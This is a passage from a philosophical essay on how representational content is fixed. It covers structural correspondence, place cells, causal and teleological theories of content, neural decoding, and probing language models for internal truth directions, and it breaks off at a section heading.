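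We know more about the wires than Russell thought we could know about unperceived events, so we can at least say that voltage, unlike the labels, matters to an electrical device. But this doesn't settle what the wires stand for. If we map them in order to Paris, Oslo, Rome and Cairo, voltage matches longitude from west to east as perfectly as it matched latitude under the earlier mapping, and longitude is just as legitimate a relation.

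Philosophers still disagree about how seriously the objection undermines Russell's view. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) argues that Newman failed to show that purely structural claims are uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. On the first, we learn only how many things there are. On the second, we learn how things are related but not which things they are, and this is far from trivial. The second reading may be enough for Russell, but it is little help in assigning content, because for that we need to know which wire stands for Rome.

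Newman thought that a statement about structure is worth making only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation". A structural theory of content must therefore specify which relations count, and the reasons for choosing them must not depend on the mapping the theory is meant to justify.

### Relations that a system can use

Shea chooses the relations by looking at what the system does with them. He considers requiring natural relations on both sides of the mapping, but thinks this would be too demanding and would itself need a justification. Instead, he calls a structural correspondence *exploitable* if it meets one condition on each side:

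- The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles.
- The relation among the things in the world, and those things themselves, matter to the system's tasks.

A "task" here is an outcome that the system achieves across a range of circumstances and that is explained by natural selection, learning, the system's own survival or a designer's intentions. An exploitable correspondence gives the vehicles content if it directly explains how the system performs such a task.

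Suppose a circuit compares the voltages on the wires for a lorry's present city and its destination, and sends the lorry north if the destination's voltage is higher and south if it is lower. The designer built it to get lorries to the right city along a single north–south motorway. The circuit responds to differences in voltage, and latitude explains why the lorries arrive. Longitude doesn't explain this, and nothing in the circuit responds to "outranks", so both are ruled out as what the voltages represent.

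Someone who wanted to keep "outranks" could replace the comparison with a table that has an entry for each pair of wires, so that the new circuit treats the wires exactly as "outranks" requires. Shea excludes this case by requiring that the relation among the vehicles exist independently of how later processing reacts to them. He makes the point against the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who allowed correspondences that exist only by way of an "interpretive code". If a table of reactions could create the relation, any mapping could be given a matching relation, and Newman's problem would return.

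A correspondence can exist without being of any use to an animal. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the three calls mirrors height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to its sound and doesn't compare it with the other calls. Shea concludes that no relation among the calls represents height.

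Shea says the same of the honeybee's dance, which is more surprising because its mapping is so regular. The bees that follow a dance don't compare it with another dance before they set off. On his theory, the dances get their content from correlation, so a mapping can be regular and principled even when the animal doesn't use relations among its vehicles.

By contrast, Cummins's imaginary driverless car uses such relations. A pin steers its front wheels by running along a slot in a card, and the bends in the slot match the bends in a track. As the car rolls forward, cogs on the rear axle pull the card past the pin, so distance along the card stands in for distance along the track. Shea adds that if the car kept detecting its own location and set the pin accordingly, it would no longer exploit the card's structure. The two cars could look the same to an observer as they followed the track.

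### Place cells and route choice

Shea's main biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell there fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its enclosure, such as the top right corner. A set of these cells is a good guide to where the rat is, but that alone doesn't make it a map. A rat could learn to press a lever whenever one cell fired, without using any relation between cells. The cells also aren't laid out like a map in the tissue.

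The relevant relation is *co-activation*. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because they fired in quick succession as the rat explored. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells fire in sequences that retrace routes it has taken. They also fire in sequences that trace a route it is about to take, often towards a place where it has found food.

Suppose one such sequence goes from the cell for the rat's present position to the cell for the food in three steps, and another takes five. If each step covers about the same distance, the three-step sequence corresponds to the shorter route, so a rat that always followed the sequence that finished first would take an efficient path. This is a simplification, and most models have the brain search many routes in parallel. In those models too, co-activation stands in for nearness, so the rat can compare two routes without walking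 either.

This correspondence meets both of Shea's conditions. The hippocampus responds to patterns of co-activation and not, for instance, to the colour of the cells, and the distances between places matter to a hungry rat. But the case depends on the rat using the sequences to choose its route. Shea thinks current evidence suggests that it does, and assumes so for the example. If the rat chose its route in some other way and the sequences followed from that choice, the correspondence would still exist but would not explain the rat's success.

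If he is right, a place cell can have a content that correlation could not give it. A cell linked to its neighbours by co-activation would stand for a place because of where it fits among them, even if it never responded to the rat's current position. An unlabelled dot on a road map stands for a spot on the ground in the same way.

In practice the match is never exact. Shea allows approximate correspondences, since otherwise almost nothing in a real brain would qualify. But then infinitely many slightly different scales of distance fit the same cells. He suggests choosing the correspondence that would most improve the rat's chances of reaching the food if it became more accurate, and accepts that this may leave a family of equally good mappings. Distance would still be a better candidate than light intensity, even if co-activation matched differences in light intensity more accurately, because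 distance directly explains how the rat finds its way.

### Remapping

Place cells seem to do badly on uniformity. Neuroscientists have known since the 1980s that many of them change where they fire when a rat moves to a sufficiently different enclosure, an effect called *remapping*. A cell that fired by the north wall of a square box may fire near the centre of a round one, or not at all. Two cells that fired at neighbouring spots in the first box may fire far apart in the second. When the rat goes back to the square box, the old arrangement usually returns.

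The rule "this cell stands for the north wall" therefore needs a new clause for every enclosure. But the enclosure meets the four conditions given earlier for a reasonable context variable. An experimenter can see which box the rat is in without measuring the cells' activity, and each box fixes which places a whole population of cells stands for. Changing the box also makes a difference inside the rat, since a different set of cells becomes active. Finally, a mapping that kept each cell's content fixed would have to assign contents like "north wall of the square box or centre of the round one", which would poorly explain why the rat went to the wall.

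Knowing where a cell fired in the square box often doesn't help a researcher predict where it will fire in the round one, so for 30 cells and ten boxes she may have to record 300 separate facts. But in every box, cells that activate one another stand for places near one another. She still has to measure co-activation in each box, because cells that stand for neighbouring places in one box may not do so in another. Remapping is therefore evidence against a fixed content for each cell, but not against the claim that the cells form a map of whichever box the rat is in.

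She can't count every unexpected firing as a remapping, because then no cell could ever misrepresent the rat's position. She can tell a new map from a mistake because the old arrangement returns when the rat is back in a familiar box.

### Language models

Researchers have found structural correspondences in language models too. Abdou and colleagues compared a standard three-dimensional scheme for perceived colour with the activations that colour words produce in three models, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the activations of larger models and found directions that follow the locations of landmarks and the dates of events. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), cite work on colour and direction as evidence that language models satisfy structural theories of representation.

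Iwan Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such findings are not enough. (He is not the Williams who criticised Lewis on natural properties.) He is concerned with models that only receive and produce text. Bender and Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. They argued that the octopus has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. A structural correspondence seems to offer a way, because it doesn't require contact with coconuts.

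But the text also has its own structure. If people use the words "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, a model that mirrors how people use colour words will also mirror the colours to some extent. The match with colours could then be a by-product of the match with words. As with latitude and longitude, one internal structure matches two external ones, and the match alone does not show which one the model represents.

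Williams therefore applies Shea's two conditions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, requires the model's processing to respond to the relation between activations, not just to each activation separately. He finds some evidence for this in work by Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. At certain layers the models added a particular vector to their activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams suggests that the model may compute the step from France to Paris and apply the same step to Poland, but he admits that this goes beyond the evidence.

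The second condition, *success relevance*, is that the model must do better at its task because its internal structure matches the structure in the world. To check this, we have to know what the task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but almost everyone kept writing that it was Warsaw. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write.

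Williams uses training to decide between these descriptions. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text, whether or not the text is true. Many models then go through a second stage, in which human raters reward answers for being helpful and honest. He concludes that the second stage can give a model the task of saying what is true. One could object that raters reward what they believe to be true, so raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw".

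A model trained only to predict text might still represent the world as a means of predicting text. For example, it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the real capitals and then introducing errors. But it could also rely entirely on which words occur together. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, so the structure of the text and the structure of the world differ in places. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match one structure more closely, then the other, and see which change improves its performance more. Performance would mean how well the model predicts text if it was trained only to do that, and how accurately it answers questions if it was also trained on human ratings.

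The closest existing work Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find directions that tracked latitude and longitude in two models. When they pushed the activation for a city away from its correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already close to their best. This is better evidence than a match alone because it shows that disrupting the match makes the answers worse. But both models had been trained only to predict text, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were instead of whether they were true. They also did not try the rival adjustment, which would push the activation towards the patterns in which place names occur together, so their result does not show whether the models relied on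 geography or on how people write about it.

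## Does the system itself use the mapping?

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to explain why philosophers in the 1970s began to look for the source of content in causes instead of resemblance. The photograph is of Judy even if nobody interprets it, and a similar condition can serve as a test for mappings. A mapping passes if its contents depend on what causes the vehicles, on how later parts of the system respond to them, or on the history that shaped both, and fails if its contents depend only on an observer's choice.

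### Horses and cows on dark nights

Suppose a certain firing pattern occurs in a woman's brain whenever she sees a horse, and also occurs one dark night when she sees a cow. The disjunction problem is to explain why the pattern means "horse" rather than "horse or cow on a dark night", which would make her response to the cow correct. The best-known version of the problem comes from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

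The disjunctive mapping follows a rule that will keep giving the right answer for new horses and new cows, so it is not gerrymandered in the way Putnam's labels for the rock were. It is also a better predictor than "horse" of when the pattern will occur. Uniformity therefore gives us no reason to reject it.

The pattern has other causes that we would not want to include in its content. A drug, an electrode, or the question "Which animal does a jockey ride?" might also produce it. Horses produce it through an image on the retina, so we need a reason to say that the pattern represents the horse and not the image. A theorist who hopes to explain content in purely physical terms must exclude all these causes without using words like "mean" or "about".

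One proposal is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. Fodor objected that the pattern could then equally mean "horse in daylight". Even if it means "horse" in daylight, it might still mean "horse or cow" in the dark. The proposal also fails to exclude the retinal image, which is present in daylight too.

### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske based his account of content on information. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that carrying information is factive for Dretske: a state can't carry false information, just as smoke can't be a natural sign of fire when there is no fire. To allow for error, he proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content during learning and keeps it afterward. For example, a teacher might train a child in good light to respond to horses and not to cows. If a cow later triggers the same state on a dark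 night, the child has mistaken it for a horse.

Fodor replied that learning has no clear end, since children go on using words rightly and wrongly for a long time. He also pointed out that if the child had met a cow on a dark night just before the training ended, the cow would have triggered the state, so we could equally say that the child had learned the content "horse or cow on a dark night". The training examples fit both contents, just as they do with plus and quus. We could answer that the teacher had horses in mind, but the teacher's intentions also have contents that need explaining.

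Frogs snap at flies, but also at pellets that an experimenter tosses past them. Nobody teaches them to do this, so there is no learning period to consult. Dretske also appealed to functions, which can come from evolution as well as learning. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, and which one it measures depends on what the instrument is for. The frog's visual state might likewise have the function of indicating flies, which would make its response to a pellet a mistake. But if nearly all the small dark moving things that the frog's ancestors met were flies, the state's function might equally be to indicate small dark moving things, which include pellets.

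### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares two causal laws: horses cause the pattern, and cows on dark nights cause it. The cows do so only because people mistake them for horses. If horses stopped causing the pattern, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because the woman had bought a better torch, horses would go on as before. On Fodor's theory, a state *X* means "horse" if it meets three conditions:

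1. It is a law that horses cause *X*.
2. If anything else causes *X*, it does so only because horses do, and horses do not cause *X* because of it.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about horses would break the others at once.

The third condition is meant to rule out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean "food".

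The theory excludes "horse or cow on a dark night" without appealing to a teacher or a history. Its result for the frog is less welcome, because it implies that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. If all flies turned white and no longer triggered the frog's visual state, small dark moving things, such as pellets, would still trigger it. But if small dark moving things stopped triggering it, ordinary flies would stop too. The law about flies therefore depends on the law about small dark moving things, so the state means "small dark moving thing".

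The same reasoning can imply that the state represents a retinal image rather than flies or pellets. Flies and pellets trigger the state only because they cast a certain kind of image on the retina, and anything else that cast that image would trigger it too. For horses the result may be even worse, because a horse can produce the pattern through many different images and sounds. Breaking the link between any one of these and the pattern would leave the other links intact. There may then be no single law on which the rest depend, and the theory would give the pattern no content.

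Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that electrodes also violate the second condition, because an electrode can produce a firing pattern whether or not horses can. Critics have also asked what could make the other laws depend on the law about horses. It would be circular to answer that cows trigger the pattern because it means "horse" and the woman confuses the two animals, since the dependence was supposed to explain why the pattern has that content.

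### Millikan and Neander on the frog

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both appeal to natural selection. As Harding notes, Millikan emphasises the part of a system that consumes a representation, while Neander emphasises the part that produces it. They therefore assign different contents to the frog's representation.

The consumer in the frog is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue and swallows. Frogs have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors, which it could do only when the thing in front of the frog was nourishing. On Millikan's theory, the visual state therefore means "frog food", and it misrepresents a pellet because swallowing pellets never helped a frog to survive.

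This still leaves several candidates, because whatever an ancestor ate when it fed successfully was at once a fly, an insect and something nutritious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for imaginary rabbits that freeze when certain neurons fire. Dogs trigger these neurons, and so do things that merely look like dogs. Millikan and Neander both argued that the neurons represent dogs, because look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar answered that we best explain the rabbits' survival by saying that the neurons represent a certain kind of predator.

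The producer in the frog is the visual mechanism. Neander holds that evolution selected it for responding to small dark moving things, because that is how it found flies. On her theory the state means "small dark moving thing", so the frog represents the pellet correctly and is unlucky. An error would require a malfunction, such as a damaged visual system producing the state when a large pale leaf went by. Her theory agrees well with how physiologists describe visual cells, but the mechanism also responds to images on the retina, and Neander needs a further reason to exclude those images as the content.

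Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact of frog anatomy and evolution and still disagree about which facts determine content. Causes and history can exclude share prices and days of the week from the content of the frog's state, but they leave a short list of candidates, and the choice among those depends on the theory. Natural selection also seems an unlikely source for some contents, such as skyscrapers, because representing them gave our ancestors no advantage. Fodor doubted that selection could act on individual mental states at all.

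### Correlations that explain success

For correlations, as for matching structure, Shea looks to the system's tasks, which he calls its *task functions*. A vehicle usually correlates with many things. He holds that it represents those whose correlation with it plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. A correlation's role is mediated if the explanation depends on a further correlation.

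Certain cells in the frog's retina fire when a little black thing goes by. This correlation helps explain why frogs with such cells survived, but only if we add that little black things were usually nutritious. The cells' correlation with nutritious flying objects helps explain their survival without that addition. On Shea's account, the cells therefore represent nutritious flying objects, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

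Shea illustrates the idea with an imaginary device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One component, *r*, registers where the device is, and another, *t*, registers where it has previously found power. A third computes the difference, *δ* = *t* − *r*, and a fourth, *a*, drives the wheels at a rate that depends on *δ*. If the device is at 3 and the power source is at 8, *δ* is 5, and the device moves forward until *δ* reaches 0. Suppose also that the device is on a workbench with a lamp at one end, so the light fades steadily along the line.

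| Component | Explains success directly | Explains success only with a further link |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Position of the device | Activity of its sensors, or brightness where it stands |
| *t* | Location of the power source | Brightness at the power source |
| *δ* | Distance to the power source | Difference in brightness |
| *a* | Velocity of the device | Speed at which the wheels turn |

The contents in the middle column also fit together as steps in a calculation. If we instead said that *r* and *δ* both represent the distance to the power source, though *r* does so less reliably, we could no longer explain why the device subtracts one quantity from another.

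Some indeterminacy remains here too, because component *t* correlates equally well with the location of a power source and with the location of somewhere worth reaching, and both correlations explain the device's success equally directly. Shea accepts that nothing about such a simple device favours one over the other. The same may be true of the frog, since "nutritious flying object" and "thing that helps a frog survive" seem to explain its success about equally well.

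He also points out that neuroscientists already use a method close to his theory. In one kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between pairs of images that earn rewards with changing probabilities. Researchers first work out which algorithms could produce the observed choices. They then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls, trial by trial, with the quantities each algorithm needs, such as the expected reward. They therefore look only for correlations that would explain how people perform the task.

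### What an experimenter can decode

Many experiments on the brain use a simpler method called *pattern decoding*. A person lies in a scanner that measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. On some trials she sees stripes that slant left, and on others stripes that slant right. Each trial yields a list of numbers, one for each voxel. The researchers use a computer program, the *classifier*, to find a rule that separates the two kinds of stripe in some of the trials. They then test the rule on the remaining trials. If it does better than chance, the voxels carry information about the direction of the stripes.

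In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name *decoder's dictum* for an inference that researchers often make: if an experimenter can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, because a classifier may rely on information that the brain doesn't use.

For example, a machine might count the items in a box, up to seven, and store the count in three switches worth 4, 2 and 1. Six items turn on the first two switches and leave the third off. The machine then sends boxes with even counts to the left and boxes with odd counts to the right. The part that steers the boxes is wired only to the third switch. An experimenter who recorded all three switches could decode the exact count by adding up the values of those that were on, but the machine uses only whether the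 count is odd or even.

Successful decoding can also mislead an experimenter about the form in which a system stores information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The decoding worked because binary and decimal numbers map systematically onto each other, even though they are different representational schemes.

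### Linear decoders as stand-ins for neurons

Researchers know that decoding can be too powerful. The cells of the retina carry all the visual information that a person can act on, so a sufficiently clever program could use their activity to decide whether she is looking at a friend or a stranger. Few people would conclude that her retina represents friendship. Researchers therefore usually restrict themselves to *linear* classifiers, which multiply the activity *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of each voxel by a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and check whether the total exceeds a threshold *b*:

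*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *w*<sub>*N*</sub>*x*<sub>*N*</sub> > *b*.

In simple models, a neuron treats the signals it receives from other neurons much as a linear classifier would. So if a linear classifier can separate two patterns, a single neuron further along could separate them too, provided it received the same signals with suitable weights. Some researchers define information as "explicitly" represented when a linear classifier can read it out.

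But the fact that a neuron could read out some information does not show that any neuron does. For example, adding up the values of the three switches is a linear operation, but no part of the machine performs it. The comparison is also weaker for brain scans than for recordings from single cells, because a voxel contains a very large number of neurons and no neuron receives their average activity as input.

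Ritchie and colleagues add that researchers often don't know which signal a linear classifier is using. The primary visual cortex contains columns of cells that respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and classifiers can decode the angle of stripes well from activity there. But a typical voxel is too large to pick out individual columns. The classifier might be using slight imbalances in how the voxels sample the columns, larger biases in how the area maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the striped image. So even in an area already known to represent angles, the classifier may be using something other than that representation.

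Researchers also cannot find the right area by looking for the best decoding. Most cells in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. But in one study, classifiers identified the direction with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65 per cent from V5. Poor decoding does not show that an area lacks a representation either. In macaques, recordings from single cells show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but researchers could not decode this from brain scans of the same areas.

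A link to behaviour provides better evidence. In another study, people in a scanner had to tell shapes apart. The researchers could decode a shape's category from the lateral occipital complex only on trials when the person answered correctly, but they could decode it from an earlier visual area equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that the person's answer depended on the information in the lateral occipital complex and not on that in the earlier area.

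Ritchie and colleagues do not think that predicting behaviour is enough, since an area may carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. They suggest starting from a psychological model of how people make the judgment. According to one such model, people take longer to classify things close to the boundary between two categories. Correspondingly, two studies found that people responded faster when their pattern of brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary. This makes it more likely that the brain uses the information in the form the classifier found, though Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that it settles what the activity represents.

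### Harding's three criteria

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and change it as they like. Harding uses this access to turn her three criteria for language models (information, use and misrepresentation) into experiments. She divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output.

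To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a separate model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. Suppose the property, *Z*, is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The information that the activations *h* carry about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) measures our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) measures what remains afterwards. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, cannot be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*). If the error is small, the activations must therefore carry a good deal of information about the property.

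To test whether a model uses information about a property, the researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about that property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses information about number, removing that information should bring the probabilities closer to 50 per cent each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but this would not show that it had been using information about number.

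In the sorting machine, setting the third switch at random would send half the boxes the wrong way, but doing the same to the other two would make no difference. The machine therefore passes the test for whether the count is odd or even. It doesn't pass for whether the count is more than three, even though an experimenter could decode that too.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with an input that the model gets wrong, such as Harding's sentence about waltzes, which BERT supposedly rejects because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher then changes the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical. Herrmann and Levinstein, who write about beliefs in language models, consider this third criterion redundant for their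 purposes.

Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the downstream part of the model, much as linear classifiers are used as stand-ins for neurons. We know exactly what arithmetic the later layers perform, but that does not tell us how they decode a property like number. She therefore requires a change to affect every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the downstream part, not just one. She provisionally suggests that these probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but leaves open which ones qualify. Researchers can train several probes, but this only approximates her requirement.

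These experiments give better evidence of use than decoding alone, but they do not always identify a single content. Two properties may be so closely correlated that nobody can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which property the activations represent.

### One task or many

Harding's criteria apply to a system performing a task, which the researcher specifies as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Cameron Yetman objects in *Representation in large language models* that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. If someone has a map of Toronto, the map should explain how she gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman therefore asks whether a state carries information the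 system can exploit about a feature, and whether the state plays a causal role in robust behaviour related to that feature, across the tasks where the feature matters.

One could reply on Harding's behalf that researchers can repeat her tests on many tasks. If the same activations pass on all of them, researchers can make the general claim, and if the activations pass on only a few, it is useful to know which. But repetition does not solve a problem raised by Yetman's other examples. Someone who always holds the map's compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, yet the map still explains where she goes, so success is a poor guide to whether she has a map.

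The sorting machine has the same problem. If a researcher specifies the task as sending *even* boxes to the right, the machine gets every box wrong. Setting the third switch at random would then improve its results from no boxes correct to about half, so the switch would fail the test for use even though nothing in the machine has changed. On Yetman's criteria, the switch represents whether the count is odd or even under either description of the task, because it still controls where the boxes go.

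This matters for arbitrariness because a researcher who is free to choose the task has some influence over the content. Harding deliberately specifies the task to avoid the question of how a model's states come to be about the world at all. Shea's account gives the researcher less choice, because a system's history determines its task functions. For the sorting machine, we could ask what its designer wanted. Language models are harder, since developers train them in several stages with different goals, and people use them for tasks that no training stage targeted.

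## How is uniformity tested in language models?

Researchers usually test a language model for uniformity with a probe, which serves as the rule for assigning contents, and the content they have studied most is truth. They want to know whether a model has an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and whether it marks sentences about cities in the same way as sentences about chemistry. If it did, people could compare the model's output with what its activations mark as true.

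### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. They collected 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They gave each sentence to a model and recorded the activations of one layer at the final full stop, where information from the whole sentence can collect. They then subtracted the average activation vector. If *h* is the result, the probe estimates the probability that the sentence is true as

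*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

The product *w* · *h* measures how far *h* extends along the direction *w*, and *σ* converts this into an estimate between 0 and 1. A training algorithm adjusts *w* until the estimates agree as well as possible with the labels on 1,116 of the sentences. The researchers then test the probe on the other 478. They call *w* a *truth direction*.

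The probe's score is its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one.

A high score does not by itself show that the model represents truth. The activations may carry some other property that goes with truth in these sentences, or the probe may compute the answer itself. The second problem arises with flexible probes, which have layers of their own. Suppose we train one to predict whether each word in a text is a noun. The activations reveal which word the model is reading, so a large enough probe can memorise a table of which words are nouns. The mapping would then be in the probe, like the lookup table that decodes a rock. Testing on new sentences would not expose this, because most of their words would have appeared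 in the training text.

### Control tasks and description length

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it for every occurrence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A model trained on ordinary English has no reason to represent these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, and defined

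selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On one layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got about 97 per cent of the real labels right and about 71 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was about 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer did equally well on the real labels but got about 93 per cent of the random ones right, so its selectivity was under 5 points. The second probe's success on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

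This control depends on words that recur. If we gave random truth values to whole sentences, no probe, however flexible, could predict them for new sentences. Researchers who study truth therefore mostly limit the probe instead, by making it linear.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine two people who both have the activations, while only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of *t* labels in full. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block, and so on. If there are *K* possible labels, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label *i*, the total length is

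*L* = *t* log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i* > *t*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Suppose there are 1,000 true-or-false labels and the first block contains 100, which take one bit each. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 95 per cent, each remaining label takes about 0.07 bits, and the total is about 167 bits. If the probe can only guess until it has seen 800 labels, the total is about 815 bits, even though both probes end up equally accurate. Voita and Titov found that this measure separated real labels from random ones when accuracy hardly did, and that it depended less on the size of the probe.

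Both remedies help show how much of the mapping the probe had to learn, but not whether an easily decoded property is truth or something that accompanies it.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a language model's state belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the verdicts that we decode from the state are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
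- *Coherence*: the verdicts fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and a rewording gets the same verdict as the original.
- *Uniformity*: the representation of truth is the same in every domain, and so is the scheme for decoding it.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate for a belief, to produce its output.

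A representation that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail on uniformity. Models could range from having a single direction in a single layer that represented truth on any topic to having no consistent direction even within a narrow domain. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between. A model without a uniform representation might still track truth piecemeal, without having one state that represented it.

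Uniformity matters most for questions that nobody can answer yet. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which excludes claims about free will or the economy in 2050. They can check coherence on open questions. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a coherent model should treat exactly one of those claims as true. But many properties other than truth would also pass this check. If a scheme for assigning content has worked unchanged in many domains, researchers have some reason to trust it in one where they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity partly because it helps investigators in this way.

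For Herrmann and Levinstein, the scheme includes the sign of the direction. Suppose true sentences about cities lie at +3 along some direction and false ones at −3, and the values are reversed for sentences about chemical elements. The same line in activation space separates true from false in both domains, but a probe trained on cities would get every sentence about elements wrong. To decode sentences about a third subject, someone would have to find out which scheme applied, and that might be impossible without labels.

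### Negated sentences

In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed how easily a probe can fail on new sentences. They rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and applied it to LLaMA 30b. They trained it on statements about all but one of seven subjects, such as animals, companies and inventions, and tested it on the subject they had left out. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time on scientific facts. They then tested it on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

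| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Even after further training on the original versions of the scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes still did little better than chance.

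Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a property that coincided with truth only in the training data. That property could be "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". This is a practical case of Goodman's "grue" problem. Adding negated sentences to the training data excludes the first candidate. The others are harder to exclude because people have to label the sentences, so they choose ones whose truth is settled, and most of these are also commonly believed and easy to look up.

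Another method avoids labels by relying on coherence. Collin Burns and colleagues gave a model pairs of opposite sentences and trained a probe to assign them probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> that made

(1 − *p*<sup>+</sup> − *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

as small as possible. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that plays safe by giving both sentences 0.5. But any property that exactly one sentence in each pair has can make the total zero. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the probes reached low totals but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", although Burns and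 colleagues had included a step meant to prevent this.

### A second direction

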